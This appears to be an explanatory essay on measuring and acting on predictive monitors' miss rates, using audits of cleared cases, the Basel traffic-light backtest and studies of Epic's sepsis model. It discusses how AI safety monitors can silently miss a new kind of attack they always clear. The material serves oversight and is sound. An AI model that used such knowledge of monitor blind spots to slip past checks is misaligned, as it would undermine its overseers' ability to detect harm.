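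A forecast can match the measured failure rate even when both are wrong. OpenAI used the same AI grader before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if the grader misses half of the fabricated facts both times, the two rates can match perfectly and both be half the true rate. The replies that the grader passed therefore need the same random audit as requests that a monitor cleared.

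A record of past forecasts also has a selective-labels problem, because only released models have outcomes. If a developer cancels every launch with a forecast above 10 per 100,000, nobody finds out which of those forecasts were too high, so the record can make the method look more prone to under-prediction than it is. The developer should keep the forecasts for cancelled models on record and mark their outcomes as unknown. Where it is safe, a limited trial of some of those models would supply part of the missing evidence.

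## Watch the predictor in use and decide when to withdraw it

An operator can easily count a monitor's alarms but can't tell from the count how many dangers the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 requests in a week and flags 500, of which 80 are dangerous. It clears the other 9,500, including 20 dangerous ones, so its miss rate is 20%. The next week's traffic is the same, except that 80 of the harmless requests are replaced by attacks of a new kind that the monitor always clears. The monitor still flags 500 requests, 80 of them dangerous, but it now misses 100 of 180 dangers, or 56%.

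Alarms can also become more common while the miss rate stays the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* follows models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one, alerts and false alarms rose over the years but the rate of missed cases was stable, probably because patients' records came to contain more observations.

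### Auditing a random sample of cleared cases

To measure misses, someone has to look for them among the cleared cases. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about online platforms, where the missed violations are among the content that stayed visible.

Suppose the operator checks a random 95 of the 9,500 cleared requests, or 1%. Each of the 20 missed dangers has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of finding none is about 0.99^20, or 82%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator has to check about 1,300 requests.

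An audit that finds nothing still puts an upper bound on the misses, but a small audit gives a very weak one:

| Cleared requests audited | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Upper bound on missed dangers if it finds none | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 82% | about 290 | 78% |
| 500 | 34% | 55 | 41% |
| 1,300 | 5% | 20 | 20% |

(The bounds have 95% confidence, and the last column assumes that reviewers have found all 80 dangers among the flagged requests.)

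Small audits also tend to underestimate the miss rate. With 95 audited requests, the estimated number of missed dangers is usually zero and occasionally 100 or more, but it is right on average. The miss rate is this number divided by the estimated total number of dangers, which also rises when the audit finds a miss. If the audit finds one missed danger, the estimated miss rate is 100 in 180, or 56%. Over many audits, the estimates average only 10%, half the true rate. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes the same kind of bias in estimates of how many relevant documents a search has found.

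An operator might use a language model to label a large audit cheaply. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the language model's false positives matter a great deal when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the marked items are false positives. Reviewers can remove these by rechecking every marked item.

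The paper treats violations that the labeller misses as a smaller problem, since they can lower the estimate only in proportion to their share. That is reasonable when measuring all the content on a platform, but less so when auditing cases the monitor cleared. A labeller similar to the monitor may miss the same violations, so the audit could miss most of them. People should also check a random sample of the requests that both models passed.

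After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI graded the model's real replies. This grading measured how often the model misbehaved, not how often a monitor missed misbehavior.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed dangers are often concentrated among cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 500 of the 9,500 cleared requests are borderline and contain 14 of the 20 missed dangers. A random audit of 95 borderline requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one danger, compared with 18% if the 95 are drawn at random from all the cleared requests.

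To estimate the total number of misses, the operator also has to sample the other 9,000 requests and *reweight* the results, which means weighting each danger found by the size of its group divided by the number of requests audited from it. If the operator audits 300 of the 500 borderline requests and 100 of the other 9,000, each danger found in the first group counts as 500/300, or about 1.7, and each one in the second counts as 9,000/100, or 90. The estimate is then right on average. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes the general method, which works only if every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

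Even so, there is a 94% chance that the 100 confidently cleared requests include none of the six dangers in their group. The operator then typically estimates about 14 misses instead of 20. In most of the other audits, the sample contains one danger and the estimate jumps to about 104. Finding no dangers among the 100 is also consistent with up to about 260 missed dangers in the whole group.

Sampling near the threshold therefore finds ordinary mistakes well, but it is a poor way to find a kind of attack that the monitor scores as completely harmless. The operator can use other clues to choose cases, such as complaints, earlier flags on the same account or similarity to known attacks. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses similarity between texts to find likely false positives, the opposite kind of error. Every such clue also misses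 some attacks, so part of the audit should always be a random sample of the confidently cleared cases, large enough to give a useful bound.

### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks can audit their forecasts much more easily because they learn the outcome of every forecast the next day. Each day, a bank estimates its *value-at-risk*, a loss it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A *breach* is a day when it loses more. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, introduced a fixed rule for judging these estimates in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

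The rule counts breaches over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should have 2.5 on average. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, multiplies the bank's capital requirement for market risk by a factor that depends on the count:

| Breaches | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
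| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model. A day when the bank can't calculate its loss or its value-at-risk counts as a breach, so the bank can't improve its record by failing to measure them.

The increases are roughly large enough to restore the limit's 99% coverage. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the limit covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the limit has to rise by about 14% to cover 99%, and the multiplier rises by 13%. The Committee made some of the increases larger because extreme losses are more common in real markets than a normal distribution implies.

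The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chances of each result, assuming that breaches on different days are independent:

| Days the limit really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

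A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about one year in nine. A model with twice as many breaches as it should have stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and one with three times as many, 13%. No single cut-off would give low rates of both errors, so the Committee chose three zones. Under its 1996 document, a bank in the middle zone must show that its model is sound to avoid the higher charge.

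A bank can pass under this rule by setting its limits needlessly high. The multiplier is the same for zero breaches as for four, so the test never penalises a bank for overestimating its risk. Overestimating is costly if it raises the capital the bank must hold, but the breach count doesn't measure that cost. A separate test in the current rules checks whether the risk model reproduces each trading desk's daily profits and losses. This can expose a model that values positions badly, but it doesn't directly test whether the limit is too high.

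A supervisor could detect needless caution by checking for too few breaches over several years. A correct model has an 8% chance of no breaches in 250 days, but only a 0.004% chance of none in 1,000. The operator of an AI monitor needs a similar check, because a monitor that flags everything would satisfy any rule that counts only misses.

The Committee's online rulebook still included the traffic-light rule on 29 August 2026, with the same zone boundaries as in 1996. National regulators put the Committee's standards into effect. Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA), for example, reproduces the three zones in *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*.

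### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the health-records company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their published totals give this table:

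| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and had a false alarm rate of 17%. Of the patients it cleared, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so being cleared meant only a slightly lower risk. Its AUROC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies and got 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

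Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies. A different threshold could have lowered the 67% miss rate but not raised the AUROC. The difference in definitions is a better objection because it could affect both figures.

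In a follow-up reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when limited to data from before septic patients received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which are of little use for early warning.

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said that it had also adopted the current international definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

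| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

At Michigan, the new version missed 40% of cases at a 17% false alarm rate. The old version had missed 67% at about the same false alarm rate, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. When both versions were tested on the same patients, the new one did better in all four systems. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would miss more than 40% of its cases.

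These miss rates leave out some missed cases. The study counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it omitted any that both the model and the staff overlooked. At Michigan, the researchers also excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within their first hour and had no blood count, which the model requires during that hour. Counting those cases as misses would raise the miss rate from 40% to 58%, though an alert would have had little time to help those patients.

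Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Fixing the trigger before release

Before release, the developer should write down the highest acceptable miss rate, the data used to measure it, how often someone will check it, and who has the authority to withdraw the predictor. A developer who defines failure only after seeing a bad result can always find a reason to wait. The plan should also include what happens when an audit is late or missing. Counting missing data as a failure, as the Basel rule does, is a sensible default.

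Frequent checks make it more likely that an operator will wrongly reject a good monitor. If an operator runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a good monitor, the chance of at least one false rejection within a year is 46%. The Basel test has the same weakness. Over five separate years, a correct model has a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. Under the 1996 document, supervisors count breaches every quarter, which gives the model more chances to leave the zone.

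One solution is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. Another is a *sequential test*, which allows the operator to check after every case. Suppose a 5% miss rate is acceptable and a 20% miss rate is not. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it for each dangerous case:

- After a miss, multiply the score by 20%/5%, or 4.
- After a catch, multiply it by 80%/95%, or about 0.84.
- Withdraw the monitor if the score ever reaches 20.

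If the true miss rate is 5%, each update leaves the score unchanged on average, so its average stays at 1. Because the score also can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 and the operator withdraws a good monitor is at most 5%, however long the checks continue. The operator withdraws the monitor after 3 misses in the first 9 dangerous cases, 4 in the first 18, 5 in the first 27 or 6 in the first 36. If the true miss rate is 20%, withdrawal takes about 25 dangerous cases on average.

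The dangerous cases have to be a fair sample of both catches and misses. If reviewers check every flagged request but only 1% of cleared ones, the sample will have too few misses and the score will stay too low. Labelling a random sample of all requests would avoid this, but at 1 danger per 10,000 requests, finding 25 dangers would take about 250,000 labels. Sending fresh test attacks through the live monitor every week is a quicker check. It would expose a broken data feed or a faulty update, but not a kind of attack nobody at the company has thought of, so it can't replace the audits.

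The trigger also affects how long it takes to detect a failing model. Toronto's laboratory results could have shown within a day whether the beach model's prediction had been wrong. The model missed 62% of unsafe days, so it would have failed the 5% test after about five of them. But a 5% limit would have been unrealistic, because the day-old samples that the model replaced missed 46%. A similar test of whether the model missed more than 46% would have taken about 60 unsafe days on average, and Sunnyside had only 50 in the whole season.

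Some failures justify acting before more of them accumulate. In its 1996 document, the Basel Committee treats errors in the basic workings of a model, such as misreported positions or a wrong calculation, as the most serious cause of breaches. It also treats a loss far above the limit as more worrying than one just above it. An AI developer could likewise suspend a monitor after a single catastrophic miss, or as soon as engineers find that it was reading the wrong data.

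### Recalibrating or retraining

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's probabilities or threshold without changing how it ranks cases. It is enough when the model still separates dangerous cases from safe ones but its scores have all drifted up or down. *Retraining* changes the ranking, so it can help when the model has begun to rank dangerous cases among safe ones. However, it needs more labelled data and can introduce new errors.

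To choose between recalibrating and retraining the model, the operator can check whether any threshold keeps both misses and false alarms within their limits on recent cases. If one does, recalibration may be enough. Otherwise, the model needs retraining.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model made about one more miss and seven more false alarms than its original performance implied. Because both kinds of error had increased, no threshold could have restored the original performance.

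Either repair needs a final test on fresh dangerous cases, not on the ones that set off the trigger.

### Choosing a fallback

Switching off a bad monitor can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose the invented monitor, which screens a million requests, starts missing 20% of dangers instead of 5%. If a miss is still as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor's errors do as much harm as 29,999 false alarms, compared with 100,000 for clearing every request. On these assumptions, the monitor is better than nothing until it misses more than 90% of dangers.

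The operator therefore needs a replacement ready. An older monitor that misses 10% of dangers and wrongly flags 2% of safe requests would cost 29,998, so it becomes the better choice once the new monitor's miss rate reaches 20%. If no adequate replacement exists, the operator can suspend the features that make a missed danger most harmful or, if it has enough human reviewers, send them more requests.

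The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares a week of alerts from three weeks before the first COVID-19 case with a week from three weeks after it. Daily alerts across the hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the increase could reflect sicker patients, a less accurate model or both. Pausing the alerts relieved the nurses, but we can't tell from the alert counts whether it also led to more missed sepsis.

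Bank trading desks have a more formal fallback. A desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% limit in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% limit, has to calculate its capital with the regulator's standard method instead of its own model. A desk that lost its model because it failed the test of reproducing daily profits and losses can use the model again only after it reaches that test's green zone and has met the breach limits over the previous 12 months.

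An AI developer can collect similar evidence by running the withdrawn monitor silently on live requests while the fallback makes the decisions. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study did this with Epic's original model, recording its scores after the new version took over the alerts. The developer should put the repaired monitor back in use only after it meets the original limits on new cases, including a random sample of those it would have cleared.
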